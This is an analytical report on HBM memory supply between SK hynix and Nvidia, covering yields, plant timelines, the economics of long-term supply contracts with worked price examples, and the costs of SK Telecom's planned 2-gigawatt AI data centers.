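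Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) found that Nvidia had lowered its bandwidth figure from 22 terabytes per second to 19.2 in September without announcing it. In the example above, the cut lowers the limit for a single user from 200 tokens per second to 175. The lower bandwidth still requires about 9.4 gigabits per second on each connection, 17% above the standard.

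Lowering the speed requirement may have increased supply. Chips from the same production line differ in speed, so a memory maker can sell more of them when the requirement is lower. Press reports mentioned in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) attributed the change to supply chain pressure, which fits this explanation.

### Why output rises slowly

HBM uses more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM. The vias and the wide interface take up space on each die, and some dies are lost in stacking. In 2024, Micron told investors that HBM3E needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the standard server memory, to produce the same number of bits. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4. A memory maker that moves a production line from DDR5 to HBM therefore produces much less memory overall.

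Tall stacks make the losses worse, because one bad layer can ruin the other eleven. If each layer had a 99% chance of being attached correctly, 89% of twelve-layer stacks would work. At 97% per layer, only 69% would. Makers test the dies before stacking and build in spare circuits, but they can do little for a stack whose connections have failed. SK hynix appears to be handling this well. On its third-quarter earnings call, it said that its HBM4 yield, the share of output that works, was above plan and that it had raised its target, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

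Customers then have to qualify the memory by testing whether it runs at the required speed and temperature in their own systems. SK hynix shipped its first twelve-layer HBM4 samples in March 2025. Volume shipments to Nvidia began at the end of June 2026, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026), after another fifteen months of development, testing and preparation for production. Qualification held back even Samsung, which has plenty of factories. Blackwood recounts that its HBM3E had heat problems and qualification delays, and that Nvidia was slow to adopt it.

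New memory plants take years to build. SK hynix announced in April 2024 that it would build M15X, a DRAM plant in the South Korean city of Cheongju, and expects it to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. Its first plant at Yongin, south of Seoul, is due to increase production in 2027. For Yongin and another Cheongju plant, M17, the company is bringing forward construction of the buildings but will open the clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, in stages. It will decide when to install equipment based on demand. This limits the risk of overbuilding and shortens the wait for new capacity if demand holds up.

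Memory makers used to get much of their growth from shrinking circuits to fit more bits on each wafer. SK hynix's managers said on the call that shrinking was yielding smaller and smaller gains, while products such as HBM needed more manufacturing resources, so more plants would not automatically mean more supply. They expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by around 25% in 2027. Capital spending by the large cloud companies, meanwhile, was forecast to rise by more than 60%.

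SK hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. That figure probably overstates the shortage, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have an incentive to ask for more than they need. SK hynix also benefits when customers expect scarcity, because they are then more willing to sign long contracts. Still, the company has extended its forecasts. *SK Hynix* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reported that it expected HBM to remain tight through 2027. A year later, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reported that it expected the memory shortage to last through 2030.

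Nvidia's own product plans are stronger evidence of scarcity. It originally planned to give Rubin Ultra, the GPU due in the second half of 2027, up to 1 TB of HBM4E. By August, it had tested at least three versions with different amounts of memory, according to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026). Some had only 192 or 256 GB, less than the current Rubin. The article attributed this to doubts about the supply and yield of twelve-layer HBM4E. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was moving toward eight-layer HBM.

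SK hynix's managers said that shorter stacks would spread the available DRAM over more GPUs, but would require more base dies and more stacking work. Twenty-four dies make two stacks of twelve layers or three of eight. The managers did not expect the change to reduce demand for HBM much, because each HBM4E die holds more data. If each die holds 4 GB instead of HBM4's 3 GB, an eight-layer stack holds 32 GB, only slightly less than the 36 GB in a current twelve-layer stack.

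If each GPU has less memory, companies that run AI models need more GPUs to hold the same number of conversations. In the example above, a GPU with 192 GB would have room for nine conversations instead of eighteen, so an operator would need twice as many GPUs. Li (2026) similarly wrote in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that cloud providers might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. Nvidia could sell more processors this way, but at some point buyers would compare its systems with others that offer more memory.

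### What the two companies develop together

The partnership's next product is HBM4E. SK hynix shipped twelve-layer samples to major customers in June (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers*), and the samples were undergoing qualification tests in October. The July agreement covers HBM4 and HBM4E in several configurations, so the two companies can choose the number of layers together. If HBM4E takes fifteen months to go from samples to volume shipments, as HBM4 did, it will be ready around September 2027. That would fit Rubin Ultra's schedule but leave little room for delay.

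Joint planning could also prevent a repeat of the problem with Rubin's bandwidth. Nvidia designs the memory controller, the part of the GPU that exchanges data with the HBM, and SK hynix knows what speeds it can reach in volume production. If they agree on a speed early, Nvidia is less likely to announce one that its suppliers cannot meet.

The base die offers the most scope for new designs. Because a logic chipmaker now produces it, it can include circuits for a particular customer, such as parts of the memory controller. Moving these off the GPU would free up space there for calculation. SK hynix calls such products custom HBM and said in October that it had projects under way with key customers, without naming them, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행*. Custom memory has a drawback for Nvidia because it ties the company more closely to one supplier. Nvidia could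 not simply replace a stack whose base die was designed with SK hynix with a standard one from Samsung.

The partners are also developing memory for Nvidia's Vera central processors. Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of DRAM related to the memory in phones, mounted on small replaceable modules called SOCAMMs. Nvidia lists up to 1.5 TB for each processor and 54 TB for a rack, more than two and a half times the rack's HBM. This memory can hold contexts that do not fit in HBM, but GPUs access it much more slowly. The link between a Vera processor and its two GPUs carries 1.8 TB/s, while the GPUs' HBM delivers 38.5 TB/s.

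Nvidia may be economizing here too. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* describes a reported change from 192 GB to 96 GB modules, which would halve a rack's Vera memory and leave the HBM unchanged. Before the change, memory of all kinds made up an estimated 29% of a rack's component cost, compared with a preferred level of about 20%.

Nvidia is also supplying software for SK hynix's design and manufacturing. Some of it simulates how production steps affect a transistor, or calculates the patterns that light has to print on a wafer. These jobs take a lot of computing time, and GPUs can speed them up. SK hynix is also building digital twins of its factories, which are three-dimensional models that engineers can use to test new layouts or plan routes for robots. The company eventually wants its factories to run autonomously. Faster simulation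 could shorten development, but the June announcement included no estimate of the time or money saved, and SK hynix would still need to build plants.

### HBM4 production in late 2026

SK hynix dated the formal start of HBM4 mass production and shipment to the third quarter, and expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue in the fourth quarter. It was shipping the twelve-layer version on the schedule agreed with its main customers. With HBM4 output growing at M15X, it expected total DRAM shipments to grow around 25% from the third quarter to the fourth.

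SK hynix is preparing to add stacking capacity. In mid-November, suppliers told the Korean newspaper Electronic Times that the company was discussing orders for equipment to bond, cut and inspect HBM4. *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026) reports that the equipment will probably go into P&T6, a former chip plant in Cheongju that the company has been converting to HBM. The new lines are due to run in the first half of 2027, and at full use the plant could process more than 20,000 additional wafers a month. Reusing an existing building saves time, but the lines will still need DRAM wafers from other plants.

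According to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026), SK hynix and Samsung were also aiming to begin volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027. Nvidia could then fall back on these shorter, current-generation stacks if HBM4E were late.

Reports conflicted on whether memory was delaying Vera Rubin. On 17 November, *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) described industry talk that large-scale shipments would slip to the first half of 2027, possibly because of HBM supply and faulty substrates. Two weeks later, Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center computing business, told a conference in Washington that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, its fastest production increase ever, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Buck's figure rules out a general delay,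 and Nvidia had already earned about $20 billion from Vera Rubin in the quarter to October. But Nvidia may still be shipping fewer racks than it could with more memory.

If all 1,000 racks are the 72-GPU model, Nvidia needs 576,000 stacks of HBM4 a month from its suppliers, or about 7 million DRAM dies. According to Nvidia's specifications, a 100-megawatt AI factory that uses its power-management software can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At that ratio, SK Telecom's 2-gigawatt data center would hold 800,000, which matches the number from the South Korean government's ratio. Those GPUs would need 6.4 million stacks, about as many as Nvidia would ship in eleven months at the December rate.

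## How does a long-term memory agreement divide the risk?

Under a long-term agreement (LTA), a customer commits to buy memory for several years and the maker commits to supply it. The customer risks having ordered too much, and the maker gives up some profit if prices rise sharply. SK hynix says its agreements usually last about five years and include purchase commitments, deposits, and a price that follows the market within an agreed range. Its terms with Nvidia are not public and may differ.

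### From quarterly talks to five-year contracts

Memory makers and their large customers traditionally agreed on prices and volumes for only one or two quarters, as 박 explained in June. A customer with plenty of memory in stock could order less next time, and a maker could raise prices as soon as memory ran short. Because neither side promised much, a maker could finish a new plant just as orders dried up, and a computer company could design a product only for the price of its memory to double.

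Short contracts also contributed to the industry's booms and busts. A shortage raises prices, and makers respond by building plants. The plants take years to finish and tend to open at about the same time, when demand may already have slowed. Prices then collapse, makers stop investing, and another shortage develops.

Buyers have fared worse than suppliers in the 2026 memory shortage. SK hynix's operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter. Nvidia's managers warned in August that memory costs would push down its margins, according to S&P Global (2026). Shilov reported that by November, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. This suggests that Nvidia's customers will pay for some of the increase.

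Quarterly buying also works badly for AI hardware. TrendForce pointed out that a GPU can take several years to design and validate, and that the memory has to be developed and tested alongside it. A company planning a processor for 2028 wants to know well before then that it can get the memory.

SK hynix described its new contracts on an earnings call on 29 July, five days after the San Francisco summit. Park Jun-deok, who runs its DRAM marketing, said the standard period was five years but terms varied by customer and product, according to Money Today's *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* (2026). Park said the company was still negotiating how prices should respond to the market and did not want the same fixed method for everyone. SK hynix gave more detail about the price range in October, according to 권's *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (2026).

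| Term | What SK hynix has disclosed | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually five years, with some customers asking for longer | Which customers have shorter or longer contracts |
| Volume | Customers commit to purchases over the medium to long term | Whether they can reduce or postpone them |
| Price | Follows the market within a range agreed with the customer | The width of the range and how often the price changes |
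| Deposit | Customers put money down to back their purchase plans | The amount, and when SK hynix may keep it |

SK hynix has also not said what it owes a customer if it delivers late or not at all. Either could happen with HBM, because a new generation may fail the customer's tests or have a lower yield than planned.

### A worked example of the price range

The numbers in this example are invented. A customer agrees to buy a million memory modules a year from a maker, at the market price but never for less than $80 or more than $120 each.

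| Market price | Contract price | Customer's result for the year, compared with paying the market price |
|---|---|---|
| $160 | $120 | Saves $40 million |
| $110 | $110 | No difference |
| $90 | $90 | No difference |
| $50 | $80 | Pays $30 million more |

The maker's result is the reverse. At a market price of $160, it misses out on $40 million it could have earned from other buyers, and at $50, it earns $30 million more than it would without the contract. This arrangement, which financial traders call a collar, secures the supply but gives neither side any protection on price when the market price is between $80 and $120.

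The minimum price is most valuable to the maker when the market price falls below its costs. If each module costs $40 to make and the market price drops to $30, a maker without a contract loses $10 million on a million modules. With the contract, it earns $40 million. A maker that can count on this income can keep paying for a plant through a downturn and can borrow for one more easily.

The wider the price range, the less risk the contract shifts. A range of $95 to $105 would be close to a fixed price, while one of $30 to $300 would let the market set the price almost entirely. SK hynix said in October that its contracts support stable profits but let it benefit when market prices improve. This suggests that its maximum prices are somewhat above present levels, though it gave no figures.

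The example also assumes that everybody can agree on the market price. This is fairly easy for ordinary DRAM, because research firms publish contract prices. It is harder for HBM, because a few makers sell it to a few customers, often to particular specifications, and there is hardly any open trade to take a price from. An HBM contract therefore needs another way to set the price, such as annual negotiation.

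SK hynix does seem to negotiate HBM prices yearly. Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that it had settled volumes, prices and other terms for 2027 with its main HBM customers, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. He added that the new terms reflected the higher value of HBM4 and would noticeably narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM. If a better price for HBM narrows the gap, HBM must have been the less profitable of the two, probably because SK hynix had agreed HBM prices before the price of ordinary DRAM climbed. As in the first row of the table, an early agreement can cost the maker a good deal in a boom.

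### What a deposit changes

Suppose the market price in the example has fallen to $50 and the customer wants to halve its order. It has paid a deposit of $12 per module. Under the contract, the 500,000 modules it no longer wants would cost $40 million.

If the maker could keep the deposit on those modules but claim nothing else, the customer would lose $6 million by canceling. It could then buy the same number of modules on the market for $25 million, for a total of $31 million, $9 million less than under the contract. Canceling would save just as much if the customer had no use for the modules, because taking delivery and reselling them at $50 each would lose it $15 million. The customer would save money by canceling whenever the market price fell below $68, the minimum price less the deposit. At a market price of $50, the deposit would have to be at least $30 per module to remove that saving.

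A purchase commitment lets the maker claim more than the $6 million it already holds. Commercial law generally allows a seller to recover the difference between the contract price and the market price, which is $15 million on the canceled modules. The $6 million would count toward that amount, and the customer would save nothing by canceling.

A deposit still matters a great deal, because a memory maker does not like to sue a customer it depends on for future orders. Holding the money lets it negotiate from a better position instead of having to choose between a lawsuit and a concession. It can, for example, offer to credit the deposit against modules the customer takes a year later. A deposit also discourages customers from inflating their orders during a shortage.

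### What Nvidia and SK hynix each give up

If SK hynix's contract with Nvidia resembles its others, Nvidia gives up some freedom to choose between suppliers. If Samsung offered equivalent HBM4 for less in 2028, Nvidia would still have to buy the agreed quantity from SK hynix. Nvidia would also benefit less from any fall in prices and have cash tied up in deposits. It can accept these terms because it can sell a GPU for far more than the memory in it costs, and without enough memory it would lose the sale of the whole system.

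SK hynix gives up the chance to sell the same capacity to a higher bidder. It also commits to producing the memory, so it must spend on plants before it has received most of the money. In return, it can be more confident of selling the output. The price range might suit it better than a fixed price, because it can still share in a moderate price rise.

How the two companies measure the commitment decides which of them bears the risk of a change in Nvidia's designs, and could matter as much as the price. Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for its next GPUs. If it has promised to buy a fixed number of stacks, it could meet that commitment with a third fewer DRAM dies. Shorter stacks would not reduce what it owes if it has promised to spend a fixed amount. A commitment to buy a total memory capacity would fall somewhere in between, since newer dies hold more data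 and Nvidia would need fewer of them.

### The agreements of June and July

박's report in June described Nvidia's deal with SK hynix as a two-year long-term agreement. At the briefing in Seoul, Huang said that it ran for two years or more, with opportunities to keep extending it, so two years is best understood as a minimum. He added that Nvidia was already buying billions of dollars' worth of memory from SK hynix each year and would buy much more.

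| | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two years or more, with possible extensions | Five years, according to the South Korean government |
| Status | Korean press reported a concluded supply agreement | Letter of intent |
| Value | Not published | Over $500 billion, including the data center |
| Prices and deposits | Not published | Not published |

The June agreement and the July letter are consistent if the agreement covers the first years and the letter sets out what the companies hope to add. The timing of Nvidia's commitments to suppliers, nearly all of which end by January 2029, supports this reading. The companies may also intend to replace the June agreement with a new five-year contract. They have not explained how the two documents are related.

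The choice between a two-year and a five-year agreement matters a lot to SK hynix because a new plant takes more than two years to build. Its newest DRAM plant, M15X, is taking about 32 months from announcement to full capacity. A similar plant announced in June 2026 would reach full capacity in February 2029, eight months after a two-year agreement had expired. A five-year agreement from July 2026 would let SK hynix sell the plant's output under contract for almost two and a half years at full capacity.

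Nvidia has more reason to be cautious about the later years. The memory it will need in 2030 does not exist yet, and neither side knows what it will cost to make or how many layers it will have. A five-year agreement on HBM can reserve capacity and set rules for negotiating, but the companies can hardly fix prices for products they have not designed. If they keep setting prices each year, as SK hynix did for 2027, the July framework would protect Nvidia against a shortage much better than against high prices.

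### How much memory is under contract?

SK hynix had signed long-term agreements with more than ten customers by late July 2026 and with 14 by late October. Those 14 agreements cover more than half of its production capacity in both 2027 and 2028. The company intends to keep the share at about that level in later years and use the rest of its capacity flexibly as the market changes, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*.

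On the same call, managers said that DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but they were counting demand that SK hynix was still discussing with customers as well as volumes under contract. 董 reported that the managers considered the demand under discussion very likely to turn into orders, since it came from specific purchasing plans. It is still less certain than the contracted volumes, because a customer can change a plan without losing a deposit.

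Nam described all 14 customers as global cloud providers. In Korean accounts of the call, SK hynix described them as major customers that include cloud providers. SK hynix did not name any of them, so the wording affects whether Nvidia, which is mainly a chip designer, could be among them. Nvidia is probably included if the Korean version is right, but it would not be if all 14 were cloud companies.

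Contracts for half the capacity might also bring in more or less than half the sales, because a wafer of HBM and a wafer of ordinary DRAM earn different amounts. Prices move within a range, so even SK hynix cannot say exactly what its contracts will be worth.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's commitments to all its suppliers have grown much faster than its business, from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $390 billion a year later. Nvidia expected to pay substantially all of the earlier sum by the end of fiscal 2027, some fifteen months away, according to its quarterly report of the time, which is quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. The revenue and gross margin that Nvidia published for both quarters imply that the goods it sold cost it about $61 billion a year then and $117 billion a year now. Its commitments have therefore grown from about ten months of costs to more than three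 years' worth. If sales keep growing, Nvidia will use up the supplies sooner than that, but it still now carries a risk that it used to leave largely to its suppliers.

Some of Nvidia's customers have made plans of similar length. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) announced that Amazon Web Services would deploy another 2 million of its GPUs by the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2028. If Amazon and others are firmly bound to such plans, Nvidia has passed on much of the risk, but if they can cut back, Nvidia could be left with commitments to buy memory for systems that nobody has ordered.

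Something similar happened to Nvidia on a smaller scale in 2025, when the US government began to require export licenses for the H20, a GPU designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations it could no longer use, though the cause was a political decision rather than a fall in demand. If a tenth of its present commitments went to waste, the loss would be $39 billion, or 60% of its net income in the October quarter. Nvidia could afford that, but it would have a strong incentive to ask its suppliers for easier terms first.

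### Will contracts end the boom-and-bust cycle?

SK hynix's managers think the memory business has changed. Closing the October call, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung argued that customers' trust was turning into long-term contracts and giving the company a firmer base for profits. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion, that boom and bust is giving way to a contracted business "for now".

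The industry has heard this kind of argument before. The Asia Business Daily headed part of its report on SK hynix's October 2025 call "Different from Eight Years Ago", referring to the 2017 boom, which ended in 2018. SK hynix's operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019. After another boom during the pandemic, the company lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023.

Long-term agreements existed before the second of these downturns. Micron told investors in May 2022 that annual agreements on volume accounted for more than 75% of its revenue, up from about 10% five years earlier. Most left prices open to regular negotiation. Within nine months, Micron's quarterly revenue fell 57%, from $8.6 billion to $3.7 billion. If the agreements had fixed both volume and price for 75% of its sales, revenue could not have fallen by much more than 25%, so customers must have bought less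 than they had planned, paid less, or both.

The 2026 contracts are stronger on paper because they last several years instead of one, include a minimum price, and let SK hynix hold some of the customers' money. No memory downturn has yet tested these terms, but the solar industry went through something comparable. When polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells, was scarce in the 2000s, manufacturers signed contracts of up to ten years with fixed prices and advance payments. The price then fell by more than 90%, and many buyers renegotiated while others stopped buying. The American producer Hemlock Semiconductor sued a subsidiary of SolarWorld, a German solar company, and in 2016 a US court awarded it $793 million. The subsidiary did not have the money, and SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year.

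Nvidia is in no such danger, with net income of $65 billion in a single quarter. The greater risk for SK hynix is that Nvidia uses its bargaining power. Nvidia decides whose memory goes into each new GPU, so SK hynix might well accept a lower price on an old contract to keep its place in the next product. Some of the other 14 customers may be in a similar position. A fall in AI spending would also lead many of them to ask SK hynix for relief at the same time.

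Even if every customer honored its contract, contracts for half of SK hynix's capacity would only soften a downturn. At the company's present margin, sales of 100 won cost about 20 won and leave 80 won of profit. Suppose that market prices halve, costs and volumes stay the same, and contracts set a minimum price 20% below today's level for half of sales. The contracted half then brings in 40 won and the other half 25 won, which leaves a profit of 45 won after costs, compared with 30 won without contracts. The contracts would reduce the fall in profit from 63% to 44%. Shareholders would still see this as a bust, although SK hynix would remain very profitable.

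SK hynix also expects contracts to prevent overbuilding. Song Hyun-jong, its head of corporate strategy, said in July that the risk of oversupply was limited because the company expands based on demand it has confirmed with customers. That may be true for SK hynix on its own, but it is less convincing for the industry, because Samsung and Micron are also signing long contracts and adding capacity. If customers have overestimated their needs, all three makers could build plants backed by contracts for demand that does not appear.

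The company has a larger cash cushion than in earlier downturns. At the end of September it held 114.5 trillion won in cash and owed 15.8 trillion, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. The difference is almost thirteen times its operating loss in 2023. But it could shrink before anyone needs it, because the company plans to spend much more on plants in 2027 and to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026.

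## What will SK Telecom build, who will pay for it, and can it be powered?

SK Telecom plans to fill up to 2 gigawatts of data center capacity with Nvidia systems, or roughly 800,000 to a million GPUs. By its own estimate of building costs, that would take about 140 trillion won ($95 billion), eight times its yearly revenue. It intends to build only after customers sign contracts, and in November 2026 it was still negotiating with three or four potential customers. South Korea has enough electricity for 2 gigawatts, but getting it to the right sites by 2029 will be harder.

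### What Nvidia's design covers

SK Telecom would install racks of Vera Rubin systems, with HBM4 memory from SK hynix, following Nvidia's DSX design. DSX provides tested layouts for racks, cooling and power distribution, so builders don't have to design their own. It also includes tools to simulate a site before construction, shift power between racks, and lower a site's consumption when the grid is short of power.

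SK Telecom has to provide the rest: land, permits, a grid connection, buildings, staff to run the site, customers, and the money to buy the Nvidia systems. Other SK companies can help with some of this. In July, SK Telecom founded a subsidiary, SK Hyper, to develop its largest data centers. Its chief executive counted the group's memory, energy and construction businesses among its strengths, according to *SKT "AI 경쟁은 인프라 경쟁..2~3년이 골든타임* (서, 2026).

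He also argued that the next two or three years would be the best time to enter the market, because data centers everywhere are hard to build and server memory is hard to get. Being in the same group as SK hynix may help SK Telecom less than it seems. The HBM4 would arrive inside Nvidia's racks, so Nvidia decides how much SK Telecom gets and when. Unless the letters of intent reserve systems for SK Telecom, it has to compete for them with Nvidia's other customers.

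In June, SK Telecom also agreed to join Nvidia's Cloud Partner program, a group of companies that sell computing on Nvidia systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia to support gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure for SK, Naver*. Nvidia and SK Group are setting up a joint team to study how GPUs and memory can work together better in an AI factory.

### How many GPUs fit in 2 gigawatts?

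The estimates of 800,000 and a million come from two public ratios of power to GPUs. Nvidia gave a figure of 100,000 GPUs for Naver's 200 megawatts, or 2,000 watts each. TrendForce gave a figure of 2 million "B200-equivalent" GPUs for the summit's 5 gigawatts, or 2,500 watts each.

Both ratios are rounded, and they may measure power differently. A data center's capacity can mean the power available to its computers or its total draw from the grid, including cooling and electrical losses. If Naver's 200 megawatts covers only the computers and the 5 gigawatts is the total draw, an overhead of 25% would explain the whole difference.

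The two ratios also refer to different chips. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while Naver and SK Telecom plan to use Rubin. The figure of 2 million B200 equivalents probably comes from dividing 5 gigawatts by the power that a B200 and its share of the building need. If "equivalent" referred to computing power, as the word suggests, 2 million B200 equivalents would be well under a million Rubin GPUs, because a Rubin GPU does several times as many calculations as a B200. Each Rubin GPU would then have more than 5 kilowatts, which is too much.

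For Vera Rubin, 800,000 is the safer estimate, because it also matches Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site.

### What opens in 2027, and what in 2029?

SK has several data center projects with similar dates, and it has not explained how all of them fit together.

| Project | Partner | Size | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Group's AI factory, announced October 2025 | Nvidia | More than 50,000 GPUs | First phase by late 2027 |
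| Ulsan data center, first stage | Amazon Web Services | 100 MW | Second half of 2027 |
| First factory of the AI cloud, announced June 2026 | Nvidia | Not published | 2027 |
| Gigawatt-scale data centers | Under negotiation | 5 GW in the first phase | In stages from the second half of 2029 |

At 2,000 to 2,500 watts each, the 50,000 GPUs in the factory announced in October 2025 would need 100 to 125 megawatts, at least the full capacity of the first stage at Ulsan. Amazon Web Services, SK Telecom's partner there, presumably wants much of that capacity, so SK's factory would have to start smaller or go somewhere else. The AI cloud's first factory could be the same project under a new name, since the date, the supplier and the builder's parent group all match, but neither Nvidia nor SK has confirmed this.

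Unless SK Telecom rents space from someone else, its 2027 factory can hardly be more than a tenth of the 2 gigawatts. In August it announced that it would move its existing data centers into a new company, SK Horizon. This company will have eight working sites and others under construction, including Ulsan and one in Seoul's Guro district, with 318 megawatts in total, according to 안 (2026), in *SKB 'AI DC' 분사한다…'SKT-하이퍼-호라이즌' 데이터센터 3각 체제 구축*. SK Telecom does not expect to open any of its gigawatt-scale sites before the second half of 2029, so without rented space, the 2027 factory has to share those 318 megawatts with existing customers.

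SK Hyper is responsible for the larger sites. SK Telecom's board approved its creation on 23 July, the day before the San Francisco summit. SK Hyper will acquire land, build and run substations, and find customers, according to *SKT, AIDC 100% 자회사 'SK하이퍼' 신설⋯"2030년까지 7500억 출자* (안, 2026). SK Telecom remains in charge of overall strategy and develops the AI factory as a business, its chief executive told employees in a message quoted in *정재헌 SKT 대표, 'SK하이퍼 출범' 임직원 메시지⋯"AI DC 골든타임 잡겠다* (안, 2026).

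The partnership with Nvidia probably spans all three companies, with a small first factory at an SK Horizon site and the rest on land SK Hyper has yet to secure. In November, SK Telecom's chief financial officer, Park Jong-seok, said the two businesses were split because they were at different stages. SK Horizon already had most of its contracts and financing, he said, while SK Hyper still had to sign customers and raise money.

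Ulsan is the furthest along. SK plans to add 900 megawatts to the first 100 there and to have more than 2 gigawatts across the wider southeastern region of Yeongnam, according to *정재헌 SKT 대표 "영남권에 2GW 이상 AIDC 구축…140조원 투자"* (서, 2026). The Nvidia plan, which SK announced three weeks later, is also about 2 gigawatts.

In September, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (Lee, 2026) reported that talks with global technology companies were moving quickly. *최태원 SK 회장, “울산 AI 데이터센터 협의, 900㎿까지 진척* (전, 2026) explains that SK chairman Chey Tae-won was describing progress in the talks, and that SK had not built any of the 900 megawatts. 안 reported that by 4 November SK Telecom had a building permit for part of the Ulsan capacity and was looking at several other sites. The company has mentioned the central Chungcheong region and the southwest as the next areas after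 Ulsan.

### What would it cost?

SK Telecom has not published a budget for the Nvidia project, but it has said that a 1-gigawatt AI data center usually costs about 70 trillion won, partly because memory has become so expensive (정, 2026, *韓, 아시아 AI 허브로"···SKT, 15GW 규모 AI 데이터센터 구축*). At 1,467 won to the dollar, that is $48 billion, close to the $50 billion assumed above for splitting the $500 billion headline figure. SK Telecom's chief executive used the same cost per gigawatt in July when he put the investment in the southeastern cluster at 140 trillion won, including foreign capital.

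He reportedly also said that the full 15 gigawatts SK plans for the country would cost at least 350 trillion won and need 300,000 GPUs. Neither number can be right for 15 gigawatts. At SK Telecom's own rate, 15 gigawatts would cost about 1,050 trillion won, and 350 trillion won is exactly the cost of the first 5 gigawatts. Even those 5 gigawatts would hold 2 million GPUs or more.

The next table compares the cost of 2 gigawatts with SK Telecom's finances. The revenue and profit figures are twice the combined totals for the second and third quarters of 2026.

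| | Trillion won | Share of the 140 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | 17.7 | 13% |
| Annual operating profit | 2.2 | 1.6% |
| Debt at the end of 2024, including leases | About 10 | 7% |
| Outside investment in SK Horizon | 3.1 | 2.2% |
| SK Telecom's planned investment in SK Hyper, through 2030 | 0.75 | 0.5% |

SK Telecom has spent 2 to 3 trillion won a year on its networks and other equipment in recent years. Even if it put that entire budget toward the 2 gigawatts, it would need about half a century to pay for them, so other investors, lenders or customers must provide nearly all of the money.

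### Landlord or cloud company?

How much SK Telecom pays depends mostly on who buys the GPUs. Huang told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI factory cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. If that still holds, the Nvidia systems for 2 gigawatts would cost $70 billion, or roughly 103 trillion won. The land, buildings, power equipment and cooling would account for the remaining 37 trillion won.

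SK Telecom could act as a landlord, paying only for the 37 trillion won part and renting powered space to companies that bring their own computers. Or it could become a cloud company that also owns the GPUs and rents out computing. Nvidia described the cloud model in July, writing that the partnership would let SK Telecom invest in AI infrastructure and make it available to more customers. SK Hyper's negotiations with big technology companies could lead to either arrangement.

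The cloud model would be much riskier for SK Telecom, according to a rough estimate. If lenders provide 70% of the money and SK Telecom keeps 51% of the equity, as in SK Horizon, it would have to invest 5.7 trillion won as a landlord, or about two and a half years of operating profit, compared with 21.4 trillion won as a cloud company, or nearly ten years of operating profit.

GPUs also lose their value much faster than buildings. If SK Telecom wrote off the 103 trillion won of Nvidia systems over five years, the annual charge would be about 20.5 trillion won, more than its current annual revenue. Writing off the buildings and power equipment over 20 years would add 1.9 trillion won a year, and electricity at 180 won per kilowatt-hour would add about 3.2 trillion. With 800,000 GPUs running all the time, SK Telecom would have to charge around $2.50 per GPU per hour to cover these costs, or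 about $3.60 if customers used the GPUs only 70% of the time. These prices don't include interest, staff or profit.

The landlord model could limit Nvidia's sales, because tenants that bring their own computers can also choose their own chips. Some of the most likely tenants design chips themselves. Amazon Web Services, for example, runs a growing share of its AI work on its Trainium processors. If such tenants took most of the space, SK Telecom could build 2 gigawatts of capacity in the southeast and fill much less of it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

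### Customers first, then construction

SK Telecom is responding to the risk by waiting to build until it has customers. Park told investors on 5 August that this was the company's first principle, according to *SKT의 AIDC 원칙 '고객 확보 후 구축'⋯"외부자금도 활용"* (안, 2026). Under the plan, SK Hyper first spends SK Telecom's money on land and substations, then uses these to attract customers and sign long contracts with them. It then shows the contracts to investors and lenders, who fund construction because they can see who will repay them.

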